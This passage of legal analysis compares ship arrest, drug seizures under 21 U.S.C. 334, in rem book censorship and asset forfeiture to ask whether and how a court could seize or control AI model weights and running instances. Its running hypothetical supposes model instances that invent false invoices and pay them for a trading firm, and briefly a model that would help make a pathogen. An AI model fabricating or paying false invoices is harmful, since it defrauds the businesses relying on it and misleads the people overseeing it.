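If nobody gives security, the marshal sells the ship, normally after a judgment for the plaintiff, and pays the money into court. A judge can order the sale sooner if the ship is deteriorating, if keeping it costs too much, or if the owner has taken unreasonably long to secure its release.

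All three reasons applied to the gravel vessels. Some were leaking and needed pumping, and their engines were likely to rust and seize. Custody cost more than $17,000 a month, including $10,000 for insurance, and the creditors had to pay it without knowing whether they would get it back. The owners argued that a bond would have required millions of dollars in cash. Brown upheld the sale, noting that the owners had posted no security in eight months. An owner short of money can therefore lose his ship before the court has decided whether he owes the debt, although the court then holds the proceeds in place of the ship.

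The creditors do not share the proceeds equally. Suppose a ship with an American mortgage sells for $10m and the claims against it total $13m.

| Claim | Amount owed | Amount paid | Left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody costs | $0.4m | $0.4m | $9.6m |
| Crew's wages | $0.6m | $0.6m | $9.0m |
| Salvage | $1.0m | $1.0m | $8.0m |
| Collision damage | $5.0m | $5.0m | $3.0m |
| Mortgage | $6.0m | $3.0m | $0 |
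| Owner | whatever remains | $0 | $0 |

Chapter 313 of title 46 of the U.S. Code ranks court-approved custody costs ahead of the mortgage, since without custody there would be no ship to sell. It also ranks wages, salvage and collision claims ahead of the mortgage, even if the bank recorded its mortgage years before the collision. Courts usually pay those three claims in the order shown, though some pay a salvor before wages the crew earned before the rescue. The order makes no difference here, because the fund covers all three. It would matter if the ship sold for only $6m, because the collision victim would then receive $4m of its $5m claim and the bank would receive nothing.

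In the original example the bank is still owed $3m. It can pursue the borrower for that sum but has no further claim on the ship. English courts would reach the same result on these figures, but in England an unpaid fuel supplier has no maritime lien and ranks behind the mortgage. In the United States the supplier does have a lien, which ranks behind an earlier American mortgage but ahead of a foreign one if the fuel was supplied in the United States.

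The buyer takes the ship free of all the old claims. This follows from the binding force of an in rem judgment, and the statute expressly provides for it in sales that enforce a maritime lien or a preferred mortgage. The creditors' rights move from the ship to the sale proceeds. Creditors generally gain from this, because bidders would offer much less if they feared that an unknown creditor might later arrest the ship.

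A creditor who never learned of the sale bears the loss. The newspaper notice is supposed to protect him, but a fuel supplier in Singapore is unlikely to read the legal notices in a Charleston paper. The Eastern District of Missouri also forbids a sale until the plaintiff has given actual notice, or made diligent efforts to give it, to everyone with an interest recorded at the Coast Guard's documentation office. That helps a bank with a recorded mortgage more than a sailor with unpaid wages, whose lien exists without being recorded.

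### How long an arrest can last

Neither Rule C nor Rule E limits how long an arrest can last or requires a judge to review periodically whether there is still a reason to hold the ship. An owner who asks for a hearing gets one, on whether the plaintiff had grounds for the arrest. Under the rules, the arrest is then expected to end when somebody gives security, the case fails or the marshal sells the ship.

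Detention for safety usually works differently. An English hospital that detains a psychiatric patient for treatment must renew its authority at intervals, and the patient can ask a tribunal to decide whether the reasons for detention still apply. Judges do not review a ship's arrest in this way, because the ship is held for a debt, which does not diminish with time.

A court that arrested a dangerous AI model would therefore have no procedure for deciding when the model was safe enough to release. If the case was delayed, the court could order the model sold on that ground. The buyer would take the weights free of old claims and could start running them the next day, even though the plaintiff had sued to stop anyone from running them.

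## Which object a proceeding reaches when there are many alike

An officer arresting a large merchant ship can check its identification number to confirm that he has the right one. The number normally appears on the hull and stays the same through any change of name, flag, owner or type, according to the IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping. Governments adopted the scheme in 1987, partly to prevent fraud, and it later became compulsory for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300, the IMO says. If an owner repaints the name and registers the ship in another country, the ship is still the same res, and any maritime lien remains on it.

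The nearest equivalent for model weights is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. Files with the same contents have the same hash, so an officer could use it to confirm that he had found the small company's model, but not to tell which of the four identical files he was holding. The company could also change the hash by altering one weight among billions, with no noticeable effect on the model's replies, whereas a ship keeps its number even when a yard replaces half its plating.

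### Two vehicles called 1702

An Australian court has had to decide which of two identical machines a marshal had arrested. In 2019 Guardian Offshore had a claim against a diving contractor, which was using two Seaeye Leopards, a model of remotely operated underwater vehicle. One had worked from Guardian's ship, the *Offshore Guardian*. Guardian named that vehicle as a defendant and added the other as a "surrogate", the Australian term for a ship arrested in place of the one that gave rise to the claim. In the writ, Guardian called both vehicles "1702".

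According to the Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Guardian Offshore AU Pty Ltd v Saab Seaeye Leopard 1702* (2020), the marshal fixed the warrant to a vehicle at Welshpool, Western Australia, lying under a heavy tarpaulin that hid a marking that included the number 1704. The vehicle that had worked from Guardian's ship had gone to the west coast of Africa. Lawyers for the contractor and for the vehicles' owner complained that the marshal had arrested the wrong vehicle, although they later referred to the arrested vehicle as 1702 in a letter to him.

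Justice Colvin held that the marshal had the right vehicle. The writ distinguished the two vehicles by their histories, describing one as "lately on board" the *Offshore Guardian*. The warrant omitted those words, so it referred to the other vehicle. The wrong number was a mistake about the vehicle's name, not its identity, and the court could correct it.

A court could identify a stored copy in the same way, because even identical files have different histories. An order could specify the file that the company kept in a particular data centre and used to load the instance that paid the false invoice. But the plaintiff would need records connecting the payment to that file, and probably only the company would have them.

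Guardian lost anyway. It could arrest the second vehicle as a surrogate only if the contractor owned it. The contractor claimed on its website to own both vehicles, but the purchase and lease papers showed that the owner was a separate company with the same sole director. Colvin also held that a Seaeye Leopard is not a ship, which Australian law defines as a vessel "used or constructed for use in navigation by water". IISTL's *Of ships and sea rovers* (2020), a comment from a shipping-law institute at Swansea University, compares the machine to "an overgrown air-conditioning unit". Water flows through it, it sinks if it comes off its cable, and it travels between jobs as cargo. Colvin gave some weight to the fact that, unlike most ships, it could not leave the court's territory under its own power.

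### A barge with a fish farm on top

The Singapore High Court reached the opposite result about a structure fixed to the seabed. The *Eco Spark* had been an ordinary barge called the *Winbuild 73*, with no engine or rudder. Its new owner paid a shipbuilder S$1.8m to turn it into a floating fish farm. In February 2022 a tug brought it from Indonesia to a site off Singapore, where three steel legs sunk four to six metres into the seabed held it in place. The builder claimed another S$1.64m and had the farm arrested. By then it had no flag, crew or navigational equipment, and the owner argued that it was no longer a ship.

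In the Singapore High Court's *Vallianz Shipbuilding & Engineering Pte Ltd v Owner of the vessel "ECO SPARK"* (2023), Justice Mohan held that the farm was still a ship. Courts in some older cases had looked at how the owner was using a vessel, according to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), but Mohan preferred to ask what its design made it capable of. The farm's legs could be raised again, and it had already crossed open water under tow. He sent the dispute to arbitration and kept the *Eco Spark* under arrest as security for the result.

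The builder had put the farm on top of the barge without changing the barge's basic structure, so the owner could hardly say that the *Winbuild 73* had ceased to exist. Developers sometimes alter a model in a similar way, by adding a small file of extra numbers that adjusts its replies but leaves the original weights unchanged. A court that followed Mohan's reasoning would probably treat the result as the same res. Other developers continue the training, which can change almost every weight slightly. The new model may behave much like the old one even though hardly any of the original file survives, and a judge would find little guidance in the *Eco Spark* on whether it is still the same res.

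Both courts had to classify the object before they could consider the claim, because admiralty statutes do not let a creditor arrest something merely because it is valuable. Nobody would call a file of weights a ship, so anyone who wanted to arrest one would need some other legal basis. (Whether weights are property at all is a separate question.)

### Sister ships and associated ships

In the law of arrest, sister ships are ships with the same owner, whatever their design, although the term ordinarily means ships built to the same design.

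American law does not allow sister-ship arrest to enforce a maritime lien, because the lien binds only the ship that gave rise to the claim. The plaintiff can also sue the owner in personam, but only if the owner is personally liable. If that owner cannot be found in the district, the plaintiff can attach his other property there under Supplemental Rule B. The owners of the *China* were not liable for their pilot's mistake, so the plaintiff could not have reached their other ships.

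For most claims, the 1952 Arrest Convention lets creditors arrest either the ship concerned or another ship belonging to the person who owned it when the claim arose. The English rule, in the Senior Courts Act 1981, requires that the person who would be liable on the claim owned, chartered or controlled the first ship when the claim arose and owns the other ship when the creditor starts the case. The creditor can proceed against only one ship for each claim. The Indian government relied on the English rule when it served its writ on a sister ship in the munitions case.

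Shipowners can defeat the rule by putting each ship in a company of its own, so that no ship has a sister ship. South Africa responded in its Admiralty Jurisdiction Regulation Act of 1983, which allows the arrest of an "associated ship". Two ships can be associated if the same person controls the companies that own them, even if the company that owns the arrested ship has never dealt with the creditor.

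Suppose ship A damages a pier. Company 1 owns A and B and is liable for the damage. Company 2, which has the same parent, owns C. A stranger owns D, which the same yard built from the same plans as A.

| Ship | American lien | English rule | South African rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which hit the pier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B, same owner | No | Yes, instead of A | Yes, instead of A |
| C, same parent company | No | No | Yes, instead of A |
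| D, same design | No | No | No |

A creditor cannot reach D under any of these rules, although D is the ship most like A. The buyer of an allegedly defective ferry faced a similar limit in *Virtu Fast Ferries Ltd v The Ship "Cape Leveque"* (2015), when it tried to arrest another, nearly finished vessel in the builder's yard. The Federal Court of Australia rejected the arrest on appeal because the unfinished vessel was not yet a ship, and by the time it became one, on delivery, the builder would not own it.

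These rules work well for debts, because a creditor can be paid from any valuable property the debtor owns, but they work badly for stopping a machine. If the company in the example also owned a model that drew pictures, a sister-ship rule would let the trading firm arrest the picture model over a false invoice, while the company could keep running the model that wrote the invoice. If the company had published that model's weights, a university might be running an exact copy, which the rule would not reach because the university owns it.

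### Eleven seizures of the same vitamins

Federal food and drug law comes closer to a rule based on likeness. Under section 334 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the government can seize food or drugs that are adulterated (roughly, something is wrong with the contents) or misbranded (roughly, something is wrong with the labelling). It sues the goods in a district where they are found, following admiralty procedure as closely as possible. The government doesn't always know how much it is suing. In one group of cases, the defendants were "unknown quantities" of prescription drugs, according to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Various Articles of Drugs Consisting of Unknown Quantities of Prescription Drugs* (1964).

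A manufacturer may have identical goods in warehouses across the country, and seizing them all at once could ruin the company before a court decides whether the label is false. Section 334 therefore generally allows only one seizure suit over the same alleged misbranding. It has no such limit for adulteration, so the government can seize every adulterated shipment it finds.

The limit on misbranding suits has two exceptions. The government may bring more suits once it has won a case over the same misbranding. It may also do so if officials have probable cause to believe that the product is dangerous, that its label is fraudulent, or that the label is misleading in a way that would harm buyers. Officials do not need to hold a hearing first.

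The second exception led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950). The case concerned Nutrilite, a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins. Nobody claimed that it was harmful. One version of the salesmen's booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, claimed that Nutrilite had cured or greatly helped ulcers, deafness and "worry over small things". Between September and December 1948 the government seized Nutrilite eleven times and started a separate suit each time. The distributor complained that these suits would destroy its business before any court ruled on the merits, according to the Food and Drug Administration's published notice of the case.

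The Supreme Court allowed the seizures. Justice Douglas accepted that they could do irreparable harm to a business but held that a later hearing was enough "where only property rights are concerned". The distributor could ask to have the eleven suits combined into one trial. Justice Jackson dissented because the trial court had found that the government intended to harass the distributor and damage its business before trial, and the majority had not overturned that finding. Justice Frankfurter thought the law was constitutional but would have let a court hear the complaint of abuse.

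The case also bears on AI instances, because the complaint concerned the booklet and not the capsules. The distributor revised the booklet several times, and officials made a new finding of probable cause for each of three revised versions before recommending more seizures. The same capsules with an honest booklet would have been lawful. Instances of an AI model similarly differ only in their contexts. If the trading firm had told its forty instances to pay invoices without checking them, the fault might lie largely in the instructions, as with misbranding. If the model tends to invent invoices whoever is using it, the fault lies in the weights, which is more like adulteration and gives a court a much better reason to act against every copy.

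### What one judgment does to the next shipment

A condemnation covers only the goods before the court, not bottles on a shelf in another state, although the government can now sue as many other shipments as it likes over the same misbranding. A manufacturer that fought the first case and lost usually can't argue the same point again about identical goods, but a shopkeeper who took no part in that case normally can.

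If nobody defends the goods, the court decides very little. The FDA's *Misbranding of Universal Formula* (1940) describes two government suits against the product, one of them naming ten and a half dozen bottles. Both ended in default decrees and destruction of the goods. A later owner of other bottles could still have argued that the label was accurate. A small case can still be worth bringing for its influence on others. A 2008 FDA manual allowed officials to recommend seizing goods worth less than $2,000 if they needed to establish a legal precedent.

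These rules would be easier to apply to weights than to pills. Section 334 lets the parties obtain samples of the seized goods for testing, because two bottles from the same factory may differ. Files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, so evidence about the numbers in one would be evidence about the others. The government would still have to find each file and bring it before a court with power over it.

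An order against files would not stop the instances unless it also covered the copies in memory. Section 334 also lets the government seize a plate or die used to make counterfeit drugs, and a stored copy resembles such a plate. Seizing the plate does not recall pills that have already been sold.

Section 334 also partly solves the problem that a bond lets the owner of an arrested ship use it as before. A court can return a condemned drug on a bond, but the owner must destroy it or bring it into compliance with the law. A government officer supervises the work at the owner's expense. The manufacturer of Bromo-Seltzer, facing eight seizure suits, agreed to a decree of this kind, according to the FDA's *Misbranding of Bromo-Seltzer*. The court released the goods so that the citric acid and the containers could be salvaged. If the owner does not bring condemned goods into compliance, the court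 can order them destroyed, and it cannot sell them in breach of the food and drug law.

A similar bond for weights might require the company to retrain the model and let an inspector test it before any instance ran again. Deciding what counts as compliance would be difficult. It would be much harder for an inspector to establish that a model had stopped inventing invoices than to check whether a label still carries a promise to cure ulcers, because the model might pass every test and fail in a context nobody had tried.

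### One copy of *Ulysses*

Books raise the question of copies more directly, because a censor objects to the text, and every copy contains it. In 1932 Random House, which wanted to publish James Joyce's *Ulysses* in the United States, arranged for customs officers to seize a copy arriving from France. The Tariff Act of 1930 barred obscene books from entry and let the government sue the book itself. Random House entered the case as claimant. In December 1933 Judge John Woolsey held that the novel was not obscene and could be admitted, and an appeals court agreed the following year by two votes to one.

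The res was a single imported copy of *Ulysses*. If Woolsey had ruled the other way, the government would have destroyed only that copy. His ruling in the book's favour was just as narrow in form. It did not bind a prosecutor in Boston enforcing a state obscenity law, or directly concern the edition that Random House printed in New York. In practice it mattered a great deal, because every copy had the same words, so customs officers had little reason to seize another. Random House published its edition in January 1934, without waiting for the appeal.

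A test case over one stored copy could have a similar influence. The judge would decide what happens to that one file, and the holders of identical files would read the judgment and consider what it meant for theirs. But they would be free to ignore it, so such a case is a poor way to stop a dangerous model.

### A case against a title

In Massachusetts, the state's attorney general could ask a court to declare a book obscene by naming the title as defendant, without suing any bookseller or seizing any copies. The court published notice of the case, and anyone with an interest in selling, lending or distributing the book could appear to defend it. This helped the book trade because a publisher could defend a novel without waiting for somebody to go on trial for selling it.

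The attorney general used the procedure against John Cleland's eighteenth-century novel *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure*, better known as *Fanny Hill*. The publisher, G. P. Putnam's Sons, appeared for the book, and the Massachusetts courts declared it obscene. The decree was against the title and did not order anyone to hand over a copy. But a bookseller who sold the novel afterwards could face prosecution even if he had never heard of the case. The prosecutor could use the decree as evidence that the novel was obscene, and the law treated the decree as settling that the bookseller had known this.

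The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decree in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966) without a majority opinion. Justice Brennan, writing for himself and two others, said that a book was not obscene unless it was utterly without redeeming social value, and the state court had accepted that this one might have a little. He added that a court trying a bookseller who had advertised the novel purely for its sexual content might take the advertising into account. Here the book was on trial without a seller, so in his view the court had to judge it in the abstract and consider every use that anyone might make of it, including use by people who valued it as literature.

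A court asked to condemn a set of weights as a pattern of numbers would face much the same difficulty. The company's lawyers would point to the pupil's algebra and the tenant's lease, and the false invoice would be one event among millions of ordinary conversations. The trading firm might have an excellent claim about what one instance did and a weak case against the pattern. A case against the pattern would be stronger if the harm didn't depend much on context, for example if the model would help almost anyone who asked to make a dangerous pathogen. (The Supreme Court later abandoned Brennan's definition of obscenity, but his point about judging a work in the abstract doesn't depend on it.)

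### Hearings before a mass seizure

The Supreme Court has set stricter limits on seizing books than on seizing vitamins. In *Marcus v. Search Warrant* (1961), police in Kansas City took about 11,000 copies of 280 publications under warrants that let them decide what was obscene. A judge later found that 180 of the 280 publications were not obscene. The Court held that this procedure gave too little protection to lawful publications.

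Officials in Kansas tried to be more careful, and a judge there examined seven novels before signing a warrant. The sheriff then seized 1,715 copies of 31 titles. In *A Quantity of Copies of Books v. Kansas* (1964), the Court reversed the order to destroy them. Four justices thought the judge should have heard from the distributor before letting the sheriff take the stock, because otherwise the public might lose access to lawful books during the case. Two others agreed with the result because they thought the state had no power to suppress the books at all. *Heller v. New York* (1973) later allowed officials to take one copy of a film as evidence on a judge's warrant, provided a prompt hearing was available afterwards. Officials still needed a hearing before seizing every copy to keep a work from the public.

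It would matter which of these lines of cases applied to weights. Under *Ewing*, Congress could authorise an agency to seize every copy of a model first and hold the hearing afterwards. If a court thought that taking the weights suppressed speech, it might require a hearing before a mass seizure, which would give the company time to copy them abroad. The Court accepted a similar risk, that a bookseller with notice could hide his stock, because it thought letting officials suppress lawful books without a hearing was worse. It might weigh the risks differently if the seizure was meant to stop a model from emptying bank accounts.

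### Choosing the file, the set or the pattern

The three approaches can be compared using the company's 3,000 instances, 1,000 in each data centre. Suppose all forty of the trading firm's instances are in the same data centre, and each order against files also covers the copies loaded from those files.

| Res | Nearest precedent | What the plaintiff must identify | Unrelated instances stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
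| One stored copy | A ship | The file from which the company loaded the instance that paid the invoice | 960 |
| All four files | A drug shipment in several warehouses | Every file with the same contents | 2,960 |
| The pattern of numbers | A book title | The numbers themselves | 2,960, plus any that other people are running |

A plaintiff who proceeds against one stored copy still has to choose an instance, because they have to trace the instance to find the right file. Meanwhile, the company can move the trading firm's work to another data centre. The proceeding could stop 960 uninvolved instances while the false payments continue.

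Proceeding against all four files avoids the choice, since it no longer matters which one produced the instance that paid the invoice, but the pupil and the tenant lose their help while the case goes on. Copies belonging to other people are unaffected unless the government finds them and proceeds against them too, in which case each owner at least gets a chance to object.

Proceeding against the pattern avoids the choice most completely, because the court need not find a file. It is also the broadest approach. A decree of the Massachusetts kind could make suppliers afraid to deal with a hospital in another country, even if the hospital ran the same weights under careful supervision. Anyone could evade a decree that covered only the exact numbers by changing one of them, but extending it to similar models would require the court to decide how similar a model must be to be covered.

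For a fault in the weights, the drug rule seems the best of the three, mainly because it lets the court return the files on condition that the company repairs them. It is poorly suited to a fault in one customer's instructions. The obvious remedy there is to stop the forty instances at the trading firm and leave the other 2,960 alone, but seizing the weights can't do that because all 3,000 use the same ones. The judge would have to issue an order in personam that identifies the forty instances and requires the company to stop them and not replace them with others under the same instructions.

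## Whether a court can seize model weights

A court could seize whichever copies of the weights a plaintiff chose only if those copies were property and the court had control of them. Both conditions are uncertain for a file that can sit in four data centres at once, or on the computers of thousands of strangers, though neither is disputed for a ship tied up at a pier in Charleston.

### The server, the file and the secret

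The storage device is the easiest case, because a server is personal property that a marshal could carry away. But seizing a container does not necessarily mean seizing its contents. When an American court authorised the seizure of the oil tanker *Skipper* in November 2025, the warrant named only the ship and its IMO number. HSF Kramer's *US Vessel Seizures and Pursuit of Dark Fleet Oil Tankers* points out that the warrant therefore did not cover the 1.85 million barrels of crude on board. Similarly, under copyright law, the buyer of a disk does not acquire the copyright in what is on it. If the government took one of the small company's servers through forfeiture, it would get the hardware and one stored copy of the weights.

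Courts disagree about whether a file is property separate from the device that stores it. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2007), an insurer dismissed an agent and took back the computers it had leased to him, which held his customer records and personal email. New York's highest court held that he could sue over the records just as he could over stolen paper files. The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), where a contractor refused to hand over a publisher's subscriber database until the publisher paid its bill. The court held that nobody could have such a lien over a database, because a database is not a physical thing that anyone can possess.

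The criminal cases divide in the same way. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer leaving Goldman Sachs, sent a copy of the bank's trading software to a server in Germany. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned his conviction for transporting stolen goods, partly because the bank could still use its software. New York then prosecuted him under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. The state's highest court upheld his conviction under that law in 2018, reasoning that the copy had a physical form on the German server.

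These disputes matter less in forfeiture than they might seem to. The government routinely forfeits bank balances, which are only debts that banks owe their customers. A federal forfeiture statute for drug offences expressly includes intangible property. A judge who accepts a bank balance as a res will probably also accept a file of model weights.

The company may also own a trade secret in the weights. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, and that the holder loses that property by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. Weights that a company keeps on guarded servers probably qualify, but the company loses the trade secret if it posts them on the internet.

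Copyright is the weakest of these interests. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and a federal appeals court applied that rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) to a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. People write the training program and choose the data, but an automatic process sets the weights. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that model weights are largely not copyrightable, so a developer's licence may cover little that copyright protects.

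Third parties might still have a copyright claim against the weights. Getty Images argued in the English High Court that Stability AI's image-generating model was an infringing copy of its photographs. The judge decided in November 2025 that an "article" under the copyright statute could be intangible, which helped Getty, but that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. But a Munich court held the same month that a model which could reproduce song lyrics contained copies of them.

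English law has also changed, and under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against somebody. The Act leaves judges to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, which proposed the change, had provisionally concluded in 2022 that ordinary digital files should not qualify, because one person can use a file without stopping others from using a copy.

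### Software that nobody can withhold

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had to decide whether software that nobody could stop others from using was property. The software was part of Tornado Cash, a service that pools users' cryptocurrency and lets them withdraw it to new addresses, which hides where the money came from. The service ran on smart contracts, which are programs on a shared public ledger that run automatically when someone sends them a transaction. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change or remove some of these programs.

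The Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued. The sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, let the government block "property" in which a foreigner had an interest. The Treasury argued that its regulations defined property broadly, to include contracts and services.

The Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because property in the ordinary sense can be owned, and an owner can exclude others from it. Nobody could exclude anyone from these programs. Even under the sanctions, they kept running and a North Korean hacker could still use them. The court also held that they were not contracts, because there was no other party to agree with, and not services, because they were tools that worked without anyone's effort. It left any gap in the statute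 for Congress to fill. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Openly released weights are like these programs in that, once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot stop them from running it. A court order addressed to the model would not stop them either. A judge who followed *Van Loon* would have good reason to say that nobody owns the published pattern of numbers. The developer might answer that its licence still forbids some uses, but that answer is weak on Henderson and Lemley's view of copyright.

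The Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *Van Loon* does not extend to each stored copy of a model's weights. The court looked for a power to exclude others, and the programs in that case ran on a ledger that no single person could switch off. A university that downloads a model can lock the room, refuse outsiders access and delete the file, so it has that power over its own copy even if someone else has an identical one. A court could therefore treat the university's copy as property while holding that the pattern of numbers shared by all the copies is not.

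*Van Loon* also interpreted only one statute. A judge in a forfeiture case would apply a different one, though it also uses the ordinary word "property."

### Actual and constructive control

A court has actual control of a ship when its marshal has taken possession of it. It has constructive control when someone else holds the property in a way that makes the court's eventual judgment effective. The question of constructive control arises mostly when the property is abroad, because an American marshal cannot seize money from a bank in Liechtenstein.

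Under section 1355(b) of title 28 of the U.S. Code, the government may bring a forfeiture case in any district where part of the offence took place. If the property is in a foreign country, or a foreign government has seized it, the government may also bring the case in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Barr and Colarossi (2026) write in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds* that Congress adopted this wording in 1992 because money launderers were moving assets offshore faster than prosecutors could get foreign help. The section does not specify whether the court still needs control of the property.

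The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *Meza* (1995) that a court must still have control over property abroad before it can order forfeiture. The case concerned drug money in London banks. The court did not believe that Congress had meant to change such a settled rule without saying so. It let the forfeiture go ahead because British officials had frozen the accounts and done everything else the Americans asked, which gave the American court enough control.

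The D.C. Circuit disagreed with *Meza* in 2002, in a case about money in Spain. It held that Congress had given the courts power over foreign property, and that a foreign government's cooperation "determines only the effectiveness" of a forfeiture order. *US Court of Appeals shakes up overseas forfeiture* (Alberts, 2025) reports that the Third, Fourth and Ninth Circuits also rejected *Meza*. Many judges even think the Second Circuit abandoned it a year later, though Alberts notes that this is disputed.

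The few courts that have applied *Meza* have looked for different things, as four of Alberts's examples show.

| Property | What the foreign government had done | Constructive control? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts in London | Froze the money and served court papers, always at American request | Yes |
| Aircraft in Mexico | Helped the investigation but did not seize the aircraft | No |
| Accounts in Bermuda | Froze the money on its own initiative | Yes |
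| Accounts in the United Arab Emirates | Froze the money at American request and said it would enforce an American forfeiture order | Yes |

In the Emirates case, the judge thought the freeze was enough only with the official's assurance. A freeze was also enough in the Bermuda case, although nobody in Washington had asked for it.

Suppose one of the small company's data centres is in Ireland, and an Irish court orders the operator to preserve the file containing the weights. Unlike a freeze on a bank account, which stops the customer from spending the money, this order would leave the operator able to run a thousand instances of the model from the file. To give an American court useful control, the Irish order would also have to forbid anyone to load the weights, copy them or keep running the copies already in memory.

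### The *Nasri* case

The dispute over control became constitutional in a case about an encrypted phone business. American prosecutors charged Younes Nasri, a Canadian living in Dubai, over his alleged role in selling encrypted phones to criminals. They also brought a civil forfeiture case against his money in Liechtenstein. The caption of the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Younes Nasri* (2025) lists $1,152,366.18 in one account and $53,020.18 in another. The trial court rejected his claim to the money because he had stayed abroad as a fugitive. It did not decide whether it controlled the accounts.

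On 29 October 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Nasri, holding in *USA v. Nasri* (2024) that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, requires a court to have actual or constructive control of property before it can forfeit it. The Ninth Circuit (2025) withdrew that opinion on 9 September 2025, barred its own judges and the trial courts below them from citing it as precedent, and said it would hear oral argument and issue a new opinion.

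According to *In Rem Jurisdiction in Civil Asset Forfeiture Cases*, an article by a criminal defence practice in Tampa, the court issued its new opinion on 2 September 2026 and reached the same result. It reportedly held that Congress cannot give judges power over foreign property they do not control. It also adopted the *Meza* test, under which the foreign government must in effect be acting as an agent of the United States, and a general treaty promise of help is not enough.

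The article tells defence lawyers that a court lacks control if the foreign state keeps broad discretion over whether to surrender the money. In *Meza*, however, Britain had no duty to hand over all the money, and the two governments still had to negotiate shares. The Second Circuit was satisfied because Britain would probably turn over some of it. A trial judge could therefore reasonably require less than the article suggests.

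The court required control of the property because a forfeiture judgment binds even people whose interest nobody knew about, and taking the property gives them notice. According to the Tampa article, one claimant cannot waive this protection because it also belongs to everyone else. A concurring judge went further and thought that a judgment against property the court does not control may be only an advisory opinion, which federal courts have no power to give.

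The argument that seizing property notifies its owner is harder to make for model weights than for ships. An owner whose ship disappears from its berth will soon ask where it is. If a marshal seized one copy of a published model, a hospital running another copy would not notice, because its system would keep working. Seizing every copy would give notice, but the court would first have to find them all.

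The Ninth Circuit covers California, where several large AI developers are headquartered, so its rule would matter in many cases about weights. But when the property is in a foreign country, prosecutors can avoid that rule, because section 1355(b) always lets them file in Washington, D.C., where the D.C. Circuit's 2002 decision still governs.

### Tankers taken at sea

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia authorised the seizure of the tanker *Skipper* on 26 November 2025, and American authorities seized it in international waters on 10 December, according to an order in *In the Matter of the Seizure of the MT Skipper*. The government says the tanker had carried oil for the benefit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The ship has been at anchor near Galveston, Texas, since 21 December, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Seeks Forfeiture for Tanker and Oil Cargo Seized off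 Venezuela* (2026), and prosecutors filed the forfeiture complaint in February.

In April the owner, Windward Shipmanagement Corp., asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. Both sides had finished their written arguments by 3 June 2026, when Barr and Colarossi reported that the court had not yet ruled.

Barr and Colarossi doubt that section 1355(b) applies to the case. The high seas are not a foreign country, and no foreign government seized the ship or helped seize it. The complaint does not allege that the ship or the oil had a connection to the United States, or that any relevant act took place in the District of Columbia. They also cite *Shaffer v. Heitner* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that a state court's power over property must meet the same standard of fairness as its power over a person. That standard usually requires some connection between the dispute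 and the state.

The government's possession of the ship makes the owner's case harder. In *Dodge v. United States* (1926), police had seized a motorboat used to carry liquor, though they had no authority to do so. The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture because the proper official had the boat by the time the case began. Prosecutors have not yet argued that the *Skipper*'s presence off Texas gives the court jurisdiction, and Barr and Colarossi think such an argument would leave the question of how the ship got there unanswered.

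The government can also gain control of a cargo without sending anyone to seize it. In October 2021 the Justice Department contacted the managers of two tankers in the Mediterranean, told them it had warrants for the oil on board, and directed them to send the ships to the United States. They complied, and the government sold the oil for about $51.6m. This account comes from O'Toole and Satin's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed for the Turkish trading company that claimed the oil. The company argued that neither the oil nor anyone who had handled it had any link to America. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it in April 2026, holding that the underlying terrorism statute applies to conduct abroad that affects foreign commerce. The company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

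Like a tanker manager, an international data-centre operator might comply because it wants to keep its American customers. It could send the officer a copy of the weights within hours. Whether that would amount to a seizure depends on what the operator did with the original.

### Giving weights a location

Congress has already given one kind of digital property, the domain name, a location by statute. In the 1990s speculators registered thousands of domain names containing other people's trademarks, often under false names or from abroad. Porsche sued 128 of these domain names in Virginia, and a judge dismissed the case in 1999 because trademark law did not allow a suit against the domain names themselves. Later that year Congress passed the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act, which allows such suits.

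Under the Act, a trademark owner can proceed against a domain name if the court finds that the owner cannot sue the person who registered it, either because the court has no power over that person or because a diligent search has failed to find them. The owner sues in the district of the registrar, which sold the name, or the registry, which keeps the master list for addresses with the same ending. The Act treats the name as located there. The court can cancel the name or transfer it to the trademark owner, but it cannot award damages in such a case.

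Harrods, the London department store, used the Act against sixty domain names registered by a formerly affiliated company in Buenos Aires. The Fourth Circuit held in 2002 that the case satisfied due process because the names were in Virginia and the dispute was about them. The Second Circuit soon limited the method when Mattel sued a group of Barbie-related names in New York. Mattel relied on a provision that also treats a name as located wherever someone deposits the documents controlling it with a court, but the court held that this did not let Mattel choose New York when the registrars and registry were elsewhere.

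The location that the Act assigns to a domain name is a legal fiction, but a court there has real control over the name. A domain name works only because computers around the world consult the registry's list. If a judge in Virginia orders the registry to change one entry, the name will no longer lead to the old website anywhere, including in Buenos Aires.

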